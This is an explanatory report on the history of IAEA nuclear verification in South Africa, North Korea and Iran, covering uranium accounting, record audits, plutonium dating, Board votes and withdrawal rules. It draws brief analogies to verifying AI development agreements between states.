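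The government also feared attack. Cuba began building up troops in Angola in 1975 and eventually had 50,000 there, while other countries were restricting arms sales to South Africa because of apartheid. In 1978 the government adopted a three-step plan. It would first say nothing about the bomb. If somebody threatened South African territory, it would privately tell powers such as the United States about the bomb, and if nobody intervened, it would announce or test it. The government never went beyond the first step. Stumpf says it never intended to use the bombs offensively. Many members of the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, believed that it would have dropped them on black Africans, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research group.

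All six bombs were gun-type weapons, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The uranium came from a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria. The first device was ready in November 1979, the second in December 1982 and four more between 1987 and 1989. South Africa had also made the uranium core for a seventh, and some accounts, including Kelley (2023) in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, count seven bombs. Stumpf puts the programme's cost at about $200 million, a small fraction of the estimate for Iraq's.

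De Klerk took office in September 1989, when the end of the Cold War was making the region safer. He gave the written order to dismantle the bombs on 26 February 1990, fifteen days after he released Nelson Mandela from prison. Technicians melted down the cores, and the last of the uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September 1991. South Africa had joined the NPT that July. It signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement on 16 September, and on 30 October it sent the IAEA an inventory that included the uranium but did not mention the bombs.

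### Correct and complete

In September 1991 the General Conference asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. Inspectors can verify that an inventory is correct, meaning that everything listed is there as described, by measuring what is listed. Verifying that the government has left nothing off is harder, and the inspectors had to compare what South Africa declared with what its plants could have produced since the 1970s.

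The inspectors first drew up a material balance for uranium-235. An enrichment plant concentrates uranium-235 without creating any, so all the uranium-235 that goes in should come out in either the enriched product or the depleted leftovers, apart from losses along the way.

Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 711 kg of uranium-235. Its records show that 312 kg of this ended up in highly enriched uranium and 399 kg in the leftovers, which the operator measured at 0.4% uranium-235. If the leftovers really contained 0.375%, about 25 kg of uranium-235 would be missing, which is one significant quantity, or roughly enough for a bomb. A small mistake in measuring the leftovers can therefore make it seem that this much uranium-235 is missing, or hide the fact that it is.

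South Africa had more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium, which together held far more uranium-235 than the country's bomb material did. The operators had considered the depleted uranium almost worthless and had not mixed the contents of each cylinder evenly or analysed them accurately enough for safeguards.

### Fifteen years of records

The Atomic Energy Corporation first offered the pilot plant's operating records, but the inspectors wanted more. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) lists what they received, including the accounts of both enrichment plants, the history of imports, the operator's figures for unaccounted material, and the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980. Safeguards agreements require a country to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. An AI agency that wanted to check which models a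 frontier developer had trained in earlier years would also depend on old records, so it would need a rule to preserve them before anyone had a reason to look.

The inspectors could use the records to estimate how much the plant could have produced, separately from the uranium balance. A plant's output depends on how many enrichment stages are running, for how long, and how well they work. To understate its output convincingly, South Africa would have had to falsify those figures as well as the accounts for uranium going in and out. The inspectors checked some records at random and looked closely at periods when production changed. One was an interruption that began in August 1979, when the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the plant. The plant produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981.

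Several inspectors recall the work in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, compiled by PNNL, an American government laboratory. One recalls reconstructing 15 years of operations with hand calculators. The agency also asked the FBI and organisations in other countries to date samples of the records, partly from the ink, and they all reached the same result. The inspector had never doubted the records, because he had come to recognise the habits of the people who wrote them. The dating makes it very unlikely that South Africa forged the papers for the inspection. It could not rule out false entries made when the records were first written, so it was important to compare them with electricity use and uranium flows.

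The waste was harder to check. Thousands of drums of filters, scrap and uranium deposits stood on a hill among cobras and pythons. The inspectors tried to choose drums at random but had trouble reaching those in the back rows. They wanted only a rough estimate of the contents.

South Africa withheld one set of papers from the inspectors, the shipping documents for uranium it had bought outside safeguards, because it would not identify the countries or companies that had sold it. This could have concealed extra production if the imports included low-enriched uranium, which takes less work to turn into bomb material than natural uranium does. The inspectors analysed samples and found no evidence that South Africa had fed imported low-enriched uranium into its enrichment plants.

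### How sure the agency was

In September 1992 the inspectors reported "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 balances at both enrichment plants. They thought poor measurement might explain the discrepancies, and said only that they had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

Four more visits followed. The team substantially reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant by studying its shutdowns and chemical losses. In September 1993 the agency found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Olli Heinonen attributes this result to the inspectors adding weapons uranium that South Africa had not reported before. The agency's account contradicts him, since it finds that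 production matches the original 1991 inventory.

The agency had good reason to word its conclusion cautiously. Neither of its reports gives the size of the discrepancy, so outsiders can't tell whether what remained of it was enough for a bomb. The agency also put off resolving the discrepancy at the larger plant, which made low-enriched fuel for power stations. Stumpf describes the outcome as a positive verdict by the General Conference, but in the resolution published by the IAEA, the Conference only "takes note" of the report and asks South Africa to remain transparent. According to Heinonen, the agency first drew its broader conclusion for South Africa in its 2010 safeguards statement, eight years after the country adopted an Additional Protocol.

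### Checking bombs that no longer existed

On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the weapons programme's documents. They finished on 23 March, and the next day he told parliament about the bombs. The government had reportedly feared that an earlier admission would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

The inspectors already had a clue. Perricos, who worked on the case after his time in Iraq, recalls in the PNNL interviews that South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could explain. He says the agency would have had to raise the matter if de Klerk had not spoken first. But the agency's 1992 report did not mention a weapons programme, even though inspectors had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert. They saw a corrugated metal building, which their hosts described as a store and workshop, and found no evidence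 of nuclear testing. Stumpf later disclosed that in 1987 South Africa had built a corrugated-iron shed there over one of two shafts dug for a nuclear test. The inspectors' finding was accurate, since no test had taken place, but they had missed the site's purpose.

After the announcement, the agency brought in nuclear weapons specialists, as von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos recount in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995). South Africa restricted who could see the designs. The papers were in Afrikaans, so Perricos took a Norwegian colleague who had learned to read a similar language in Belgium. They spent about four days in a vault checking the surviving papers against each other. Logbooks listed the parts that had gone into each bomb, and the serial numbers on the remaining parts matched the logbooks. A separate audit found that all the highly enriched uranium sent to the weapons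 makers had come back.

South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments, or of how it took apart its first bomb, so the inspectors relied partly on interviews. They also watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete. They considered the shafts unusable once restoring them would be harder or more expensive than digging new ones.

Kelley, who took part in the inspections, lists as his first lesson that nobody should destroy evidence before analyzing it thoroughly. In South Africa the inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining archive after three months. They had good reason, because weapons records can help someone else build a bomb. Perricos describes trucks taking the papers into the desert for burning. But without those papers, a later team could not easily repeat the check. Perricos's own notes went into the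 Director General's safe, and he does not know what became of them.

### Why South Africa was believed

South Africa wanted the inspectors to succeed. Joining the NPT promised to help end its isolation, particularly in Africa, while negotiations at home were leading to its first fully democratic election in April 1994. Many people suspect that the white government also wanted to avoid leaving nuclear weapons to the ANC. If so, the government had another reason to prove that the bombs were gone.

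The government invited inspectors to go "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". In practice, it let them visit every facility they asked to see, so they never had to request a special inspection. By September 1993 the agency had sent 22 missions to the country. Even so, Stumpf complained of unnecessary international pressure, which he thought could have derailed the process in other circumstances.

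Other governments also had to be willing to accept the result. Kelley points out that they trusted South Africa enough to let it keep large amounts of highly enriched uranium under normal safeguards. Libya, which abandoned its weapons programme in 2003, had to give up even a cylinder of uranium gas. Iraq's cooperation in early 2003 did not prevent the American invasion. South Africa's openness was necessary to its success, but it would not have been enough if the major powers had wanted to reject the inspectors' findings.

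Argentina and Brazil, rivals that had each developed enrichment technology outside comprehensive safeguards, found another way to build confidence. As civilian governments replaced military ones in the 1980s, their presidents began to visit each other's plants, and in 1991 the countries set up a joint inspectorate, ABACC. Brazilian inspectors check Argentine facilities and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones, while the IAEA inspects both and draws its own conclusions. Each neighbour has the expertise and a strong motive to look carefully. The two could agree to overlook each other's violations, but the IAEA's presence makes that harder. However, ABACC followed a political decision to end the rivalry, just as verification in South Africa followed a decision to end the weapons programme, and inspectors could not have made those decisions for the governments.

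### A larger or less willing state

Stumpf hoped that South Africa's experience might eventually help disarm the five nuclear-weapon states. The same methods would leave much more uncertainty in those states because they have made so much more material. If a country had produced 100 tonnes of plutonium and inspectors could account for 99% of it, the remaining tonne would equal 125 significant quantities.

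The method is also harder to apply to an unwilling government. Inspectors can expose a false declaration by comparing uranium, electricity and waste, so they do not have to rely entirely on trusting the state. But they need the state's permission to collect most of that evidence. South Africa supplied thousands of records and still kept its former bombs secret from the inspectors for well over a year. North Korea, whose plutonium declaration the agency was checking at about the same time, withheld the records that might have shown whether the declaration was true.

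## North Korea, a refused inspection and withdrawal from the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for selling it power reactors. It never received them. The treaty allowed 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years. Its first declaration, which reached the IAEA on 4 May 1992, listed a small reactor at Yongbyon that had been running since 1986, two much larger reactors under construction, and a "Radiochemical Laboratory" for separating plutonium from spent fuel. According to *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013), North Korea said it had run the laboratory only once, in 1990, and had obtained 90 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods. By July the inspectors' samples had begun to contradict this account.

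### Plutonium of three ages

Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, which slowly turns into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly purified plutonium contains almost none. From then on the americium builds up at a known rate, and a laboratory can use it as a clock. With the half-life of 14.4 years that *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) gives for plutonium-241, the ratio is:

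Americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(years since separation ÷ 14.4) − 1

One year after separation, there are about 4.9 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241. After two years there are about 10.1, and after three about 15.5.

Inspectors took wipe samples from inside the glove boxes where workers handle newly purified plutonium. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, reports that the samples pointed to separate purification runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Dating plutonium by its americium content can mislead if some americium survives the purification, because the plutonium then looks older than it is. But that would not explain plutonium that seemed to date from 1991, a year after the only declared run.

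The share of plutonium-240 in the waste did not match the share in the plutonium either. This share rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor, so it should be the same in plutonium and waste from the same fuel. In a later talk, Albright (2000, *Presentations by David Albright*) compared the mismatch to finding one red glove and one yellow one, which meant that the other half of each pair had to be somewhere. North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had got mixed in. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not those in the glove boxes.

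The samples showed that the declaration was probably false, but not how much plutonium it left out. If the extra plutonium came from an old Soviet-supplied research reactor, it might amount to a few tens of grams. If North Korea had secretly removed all the fuel from the Yongbyon reactor during its 1989 shutdown, it could have had enough for a bomb. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) puts the plutonium in a full core at about 8 kg, or one significant quantity, and in 1994 Albright estimated 6 to 13 kg.

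### Satellite images before the Board

Reprocessing leaves radioactive waste, so the agency could have narrowed that range by finding and measuring any waste that North Korea had hidden. American satellite photographs showed two likely stores at Yongbyon. One had a pattern of round and square holes typical of waste sites at Soviet-supplied research reactors, but North Korea later covered it with earth and landscaped it. The other was a two-storey building about 150 metres from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Trenches between the two buildings suggested that pipes connected them. In later photographs, earth hid the lower storey.

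Inspectors asked to see this building in September 1992. According to Albright, their hosts first took them to a coal plant. After waiting a weekend, they entered the right building but had to leave their equipment at a checkpoint. They saw what looked like a one-storey military storage building and disagreed afterwards about whether it held nuclear waste.

The agency asked to return and take samples from below the floor. North Korea refused because the site was military and because the agency was using information from a third party, the United States. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives the agency's answer that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration and that it could not ignore other relevant information. This is a good answer to the charge that the case rested on American intelligence, because the agency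 had found the discrepancy itself and needed the photographs mainly to know where to look next.

On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the Director General, formally requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, so Blix took the request to the Board.

Michael Wilson, then Australia's governor on the Board, describes the meeting in the IAEA's *Personal Reflections*. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States had been lobbying other governors for months and had struggled to interest some of them. Some developing countries thought the concern with safeguards was drawing attention away from technical assistance. The Board then met in closed session and looked at a sequence of the satellite photographs, the first time it had used such material. Wilson thinks the photographs were decisive, because governors could see North Korea disguising a site that inspectors had repeatedly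 asked to visit. Twenty-two of the 35 members sponsored the resolution, which gave North Korea one month to comply. The Board adopted it without a vote on 25 February, and China, North Korea's neighbour and ally, did not block it.

### The first notice of withdrawal

On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accused the agency's staff of acting on intelligence fabricated by the United States. It also said that if it opened one military site, Washington would demand another the next day. Two years later, in a paper circulated by the United Nations (1995), it argued that the agency had no right to inspect military sites.

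North Korea had some reason to worry about what an inspection might reveal to the United States, since the Korean War had ended without a peace treaty. But exempting military sites would let any government shield a bomb programme from inspection by stationing soldiers there. The agency offered to discuss ways of limiting what inspectors saw, provided they could still take samples. North Korea had also invited IAEA officials in May 1992 to visit any site they liked, but it withdrew the invitation when they asked to see these two.

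On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. This time China opposed the resolution. The year before, the Council had promised "appropriate measures" against such violations, but on 11 May it merely called on North Korea to comply. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained. According to Wilson, China would not consider economic sanctions, while Argentina and Brazil, which were also on the Council, were uncomfortable about enforcing the NPT, which they had not joined.

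The United States then opened direct talks, which North Korea had wanted all along. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it was due to take effect.

### The unloading of the reactor

Inspectors had another way to find out what had happened in 1989. If the fuel in the Yongbyon reactor had been there since 1986, it would be more radioactive than fuel loaded three years later. Fuel at the centre of a core also receives more neutrons than fuel at the edge, so inspectors could interpret a rod's radioactivity only if they knew its position in the core. They asked to set aside a few hundred of the roughly 8,000 rods from chosen positions when North Korea next refuelled the reactor.

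North Korea began unloading in May 1994 without agreeing to this. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods later, from the storage pond, when nobody could tell where each had come from. The agency expected the unloading to take at least two months, but Albright reports that workers ran a faster machine, unknown to Western intelligence, around the clock. North Korea had admitted the inspectors, but by 2 June it was too late for them to select the rods, and the unloading had destroyed the evidence they had come for.

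The fuel also contained about 25 kg of new plutonium, enough for four or five bombs if North Korea reprocessed it. The Board suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea left the agency three days later. The United States proposed sanctions in the Security Council, but China and Japan were reluctant, and North Korea had warned that sanctions would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in mid-June and brought back an offer to freeze the programme.

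### Freeze first, accounting later

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would stop its reactor and reprocessing plant, halt construction of the two larger reactors and eventually dismantle them all. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, at a cost of about $4 billion. Until the first was running, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. IAEA inspectors would stay at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

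The agreement postponed the inspection that had started the crisis. North Korea did not have to satisfy the agency about its past plutonium until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, just before the key nuclear components arrived. As Fischer sums it up, the United States accepted uncertainty about the plutonium already separated in order to stop North Korea from separating more. Critics in the United States objected that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping something the NPT already forbade, and that other countries would follow its example. Neither the agency nor its Board took part in the negotiations. Wilson thought the agreement was flawed from a safeguards point of view but possibly the best available.

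The freeze held at Yongbyon. The spent fuel's magnesium cladding was corroding in the pond, so American technicians sealed the rods in steel canisters, and they had nearly finished by April 2000. But the accounting for North Korea's nuclear material never began. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main issues. In September 2000 the agency said it would need three to four years to verify the 1992 declaration, but North Korea would not even discuss a programme of work. North Korea had little reason to hurry, because its deadline depended on the construction of the new reactors, which was running years late. The consortium poured the first concrete for a reactor in August 2002, and the target for completing it had been 2003.

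In October 2002 the United States said that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments. On 22 December North Korea began to cut the agency's seals and disable its cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out.

### Withdrawal, and the bomb

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, effective the next day. It claimed that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993. Many governments doubted that a country could restart an old notice, or leave while in breach, but the treaty's members have never agreed on whether North Korea is still one of them. In February the Board again referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action. Later that year North Korea said it had reprocessed the 8,000 rods.

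The UN Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Under an agreement among six governments, inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor another shutdown at Yongbyon. North Korea expelled them in April 2009, after the Council condemned a rocket launch, and tested a second device the next month.

No inspector has been back since, so the agency relies largely on satellite images to follow the programme. Euronews (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, said in April 2026 that the agency had confirmed a rapid increase in operations at the Yongbyon reactor. He also described more activity at the reprocessing unit and at a light-water reactor, and cited an estimate of a few dozen warheads. Satellites can show that a plant is running, but they can't measure the plutonium inside it, which is what the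 inspectors of 1992 were trying to do.

### Failed enforcement or eight years' delay

The view that detection worked and enforcement failed is mostly right, but it overstates how well detection worked. The agency's new methods exposed a false declaration within months of the first inspections, at a plant whose operators, in Albright's view, did not expect such advanced analysis. The Board backed Blix within days. The Security Council then did almost nothing, and Wilson concluded that other governments might learn from the case that refusing to compromise is to their advantage. But the reactor had run for six years before anyone inspected it, and the agency never found out how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

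The other interpretation is that early detection delayed North Korea's plutonium production by eight years. Without the freeze, North Korea could have reprocessed the 25 kg in 1994 and carried on building its two larger reactors, which it never finished. The smaller of the two was due to start in 1995 and, by Fischer's figures, could have made 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year. Seven years at that rate would be 280 to 350 kg, or about 35 to 44 significant quantities. The schedule might well have slipped, but according to *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle* (2000), a report from Albright's institute, ISIS, all three reactors would probably have been able to make weapon-grade plutonium by about 2000.

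The freeze substantially delayed North Korea's plutonium production, and the 1993 crisis that led to it might not have happened without the agency's discovery. However, the United States and its allies had to pay for the freeze, and it did not stop enrichment work elsewhere. It also left the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the spent fuel in North Korea, so the government could resume making plutonium within months of expelling the inspectors.

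### Making withdrawal costly

A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the country stays in the NPT. A government can therefore import nuclear technology under inspection, learn to use it, and then lawfully end the inspections by withdrawing from the treaty with three months' notice. After 2003, several governments and officials tried to close this gap.

At the 2005 NPT review conference, the European Union proposed that a country leaving the treaty should remain answerable for its earlier breaches, and that equipment it had acquired for peaceful use should stay under safeguards or go back to the supplier. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had just retired as the agency's head of safeguards, wanted the Security Council to settle the consequences of withdrawal in advance, so that governments would have to agree on a rule before they knew which friendly countries it would affect. Under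 his plan, a binding resolution would treat withdrawal by any country already found in non-compliance as a threat to peace, and would keep its nuclear plants and material under inspection.

None of this became a binding rule. Review conferences work by consensus, and many non-aligned countries regarded withdrawal as a sovereign right that new conditions would weaken. They were also reluctant to accept further duties while the nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals. A formal amendment needs approval from a majority of the treaty's members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the Board. Goldschmidt's plan needed only the Security Council's approval, but the Council's permanent members would have had to give up some of their freedom to protect allies in later cases.

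The Council did adopt a weaker version in Resolution 1887 of September 2009, in which it affirmed that a country that leaves the treaty remains responsible for earlier violations, promised to take up any notice of withdrawal without delay, and encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back what they had sold. Exporters can write that condition into their contracts without amending the treaty, but reclaiming a reactor from an unwilling government would be difficult. Iran has since threatened to withdraw.

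Three months' notice gave other governments little time to respond. North Korea still needed more than three years after leaving the treaty to test a bomb, but a country that left an AI agreement with the same notice period might need much less time, because it would already have the chips and the trained models.

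## Iran from the discovery of 2002 to the referral of 2026

In August 2002, an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Unlike North Korea, which left the NPT a few months later, Iran has stayed in the treaty. Inspectors have worked on its programme for more than twenty years, and for a time a 2015 deal let them track its nuclear material in unusual detail. But by late 2026 the agency no longer knew where Iran's most dangerous uranium was.

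### From exposure to sanctions

Director General Mohamed ElBaradei visited Natanz in February 2003. He saw a pilot plant with about 160 centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, and underground halls with room for about 50,000.

Building the plant in secret did not by itself break Iran's safeguards agreement, because Iran was still under the old rule, which required only about six months' notice before nuclear material arrived. It accepted the stricter rule introduced after the Gulf War only once the plant was exposed. Iran did break the agreement by failing to report uranium that it imported from China in 1991 and by using some of it to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. In November 2003 ElBaradei told the Board that Iran had been working on centrifuge enrichment for 18 years.

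Iran refused to let inspectors take samples at Kalaye until August 2003, after it had renovated the building. The inspectors still found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said these had come in on second-hand parts bought through A. Q. Khan's suppliers. Pakistan later gave the agency centrifuge parts for comparison, and by 2005 the results largely supported Iran's account. The samples revealed centrifuge work that Iran had hidden, but they did not show that Iran had made bomb-grade uranium.

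The Board knew about the breaches in 2003 but did not find Iran in non-compliance until 2005. The United States wanted to refer the case to the Security Council immediately. Britain, France and Germany preferred to keep referral as a threat, and in October 2003 they persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol. After Iran restarted a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan in August 2005, the Board made its finding on 24 September, with Russia and China abstaining. It referred the case to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, and this time both countries voted in favour.

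The delay had benefits. Iran applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006, and in that period inspectors learned much of what they know about its early work. But Iran also used the time to install equipment at Isfahan, as its chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, later said in a speech. After the referral, Iran stopped applying the protocol in response, and the agency lost some of its access.

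The Security Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran stop enriching, and imposed four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010. Iran correctly objected that the NPT does not forbid enrichment under safeguards, but the Council can impose duties beyond the treaty. From 2012, American and European measures against Iran's oil and banks did more economic damage, cutting its oil exports by roughly half. Meanwhile, the number of installed centrifuges grew from 164 in early 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. The sanctions gave Iran a strong reason to negotiate but did not stop the programme. To reach a deal, the United States also had to accept that Iran would keep some enrichment.

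### The 2015 deal

Iran, the five nuclear-weapon states, Germany and the European Union concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years and to keep no more than 300 kg of it as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. That amount of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, of which 7.4 kg is uranium-235. This is less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would not have had enough for a bomb even if it had enriched the whole stock further.

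The deal also limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges at Natanz for ten years and barred enrichment at Fordow, a mountain plant that Western leaders had exposed in 2009. Iran filled the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete and sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. American officials estimated that Iran would need at least a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

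Inspectors got powers that comprehensive safeguards do not provide. They monitored the workshops that made centrifuge rotors and the production of uranium concentrate. This monitoring was planned to last 20 years for the rotors and 25 for the concentrate. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would therefore also have needed a secret source of uranium and a secret centrifuge factory. Iran applied the Additional Protocol again, and the deal added a deadline for disputes over access. If Iran and the agency could not agree within 14 days, a commission of the eight participants had seven days to decide by five votes, and Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could supply the five votes, so Russia and China could not block a decision against Iran. Critics said 24 days was long enough to remove evidence. It was probably too short to remove every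 trace of uranium, but it might have been enough to hide computer work or tests with ordinary explosives.

Under the deal's rule for restoring sanctions, known as snapback, neither Russia nor China could use its veto to block the return of sanctions on Iran, as either could with new sanctions in an ordinary case. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

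The agency verified that Iran had carried out its first steps by 16 January 2016, and later reported that Iran was within the main limits. Iran slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water twice in 2016 and then sent the excess abroad. When President Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018, the inspectors had not reported that Iran was breaking the deal. His main objections were that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. Documents that Israel had taken from a warehouse in Tehran that January also showed that Iran had kept records of its old weapons work.

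### Back to 60%, and the finding of June 2025

Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal and then exceeded them in stages. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has enriched uranium to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the stricter rule on reporting new plants. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges, so the agency can no longer say how many Iran has. The agency lost continuity of knowledge about the centrifuges more than four years before it did so for the uranium.

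The non-compliance finding that followed was about older work. Since 2019 inspectors had found uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared, and the agency did not think Iran's explanations were credible. In May 2025 the agency judged that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. The same day Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. The visit never took place because Israel began bombing Iran that day.

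### Two wars and a referral

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the president signed the law on 2 July.

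On 9 September Director General Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Grossi said the next day that it covered every facility and provided for Iran to report on the attacked ones and the material in them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. But Britain, France and Germany had already triggered snapback on 28 August, and the Security Council's old resolutions took effect again on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China reject their return as unlawful. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the agency reported in November that Iran had done nothing to carry out the Cairo agreement. The Board passed a resolution on 20 November demanding information about the uranium, and Iran formally ended the agreement the same day.

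The IAEA reported that by 27 February 2026 inspectors had returned at least once to every facility the strikes had missed, except for one reactor in the early stages of construction. Iran had given them no access to the bombed facilities. On 26 February, Grossi attended negotiations between the United States and Iran in Geneva. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency again stopped its inspections.

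The fighting led to a preliminary deal, a memorandum that Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June. Grossi said that Iran's promise in it not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification, as Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reports. The final settlement was to deal with the enriched uranium, possibly by diluting it in Iran under the agency's supervision. Diluting the 60% stock to 3.67% with natural uranium would make about 8.8 tonnes, more than 40 times what the 2015 deal allowed Iran to hold, though the uranium would be much further from bomb material. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, before this could happen. These details come from a condensed Persian version of the agency's November report, Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

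The Board passed another resolution on 10 June, telling Iran to declare its stocks at once. On 9 September it referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

| Date | Decision of the Board | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
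| 24 September 2005 | Non-compliance finding | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Referral | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Non-compliance finding | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demand for information on the uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 9 September 2026 | Referral | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The later votes add up to fewer than 35 because some governors did not vote. The most important change since 2006 is that Russia and China, which each have a veto in the Security Council, moved from supporting referral to opposing it. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the new referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). In the Western view, the UN sanctions had already been in force for a year. Snapback had prevented Russia and China from vetoing the sanctions' return, but it could not make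 either country enforce them.

Grossi briefed the Council on 27 October and, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), urged Iran to let inspectors in immediately. In his report of 13 November he proposed "incremental steps" towards their return, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency still could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting on 19 November. In the previous quarter, the agency had carried out inspections only at Bushehr, a nuclear power plant still in operation.

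### What the strikes of 2026 hit

News reports differ on whether the second war damaged nuclear sites. AFP writes that it did, while Murphy and others describe the closed sites as those bombed in June 2025. Both are defensible. The IAEA describes the attacks of 2026 as striking "the sites of some nuclear facilities", and its list is short:

- At Natanz, satellite images from early March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant. Later images showed damage to other buildings on the site that had no nuclear use.
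- At Bushehr, Iran reported four attacks between 4 March and 27 April. A structure about 350 metres from the reactor was damaged.
- The heavy-water plant at Khondab, near Arak, suffered severe damage. Iran dated the attack to 27 March, and the agency saw the results in images two days later. The agency does not count this plant as a nuclear facility.

The second war did hit nuclear sites, but the agency's account up to June gives no sign of destruction on the scale of 2025, though satellite images could miss damage underground. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that bombing had resumed after the June memorandum and had again hit safeguarded facilities (Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). Tabnak's condensed version of the November report, which covers the following months, mentions no such strike. Najafi's claim may be right, but the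 agency has not publicly confirmed it.

### The missing uranium

Just before the first attack, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from operating records. At 60%, the stock would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. Another 184 kg, enriched to up to 20%, would contain about 1.5 more significant quantities.

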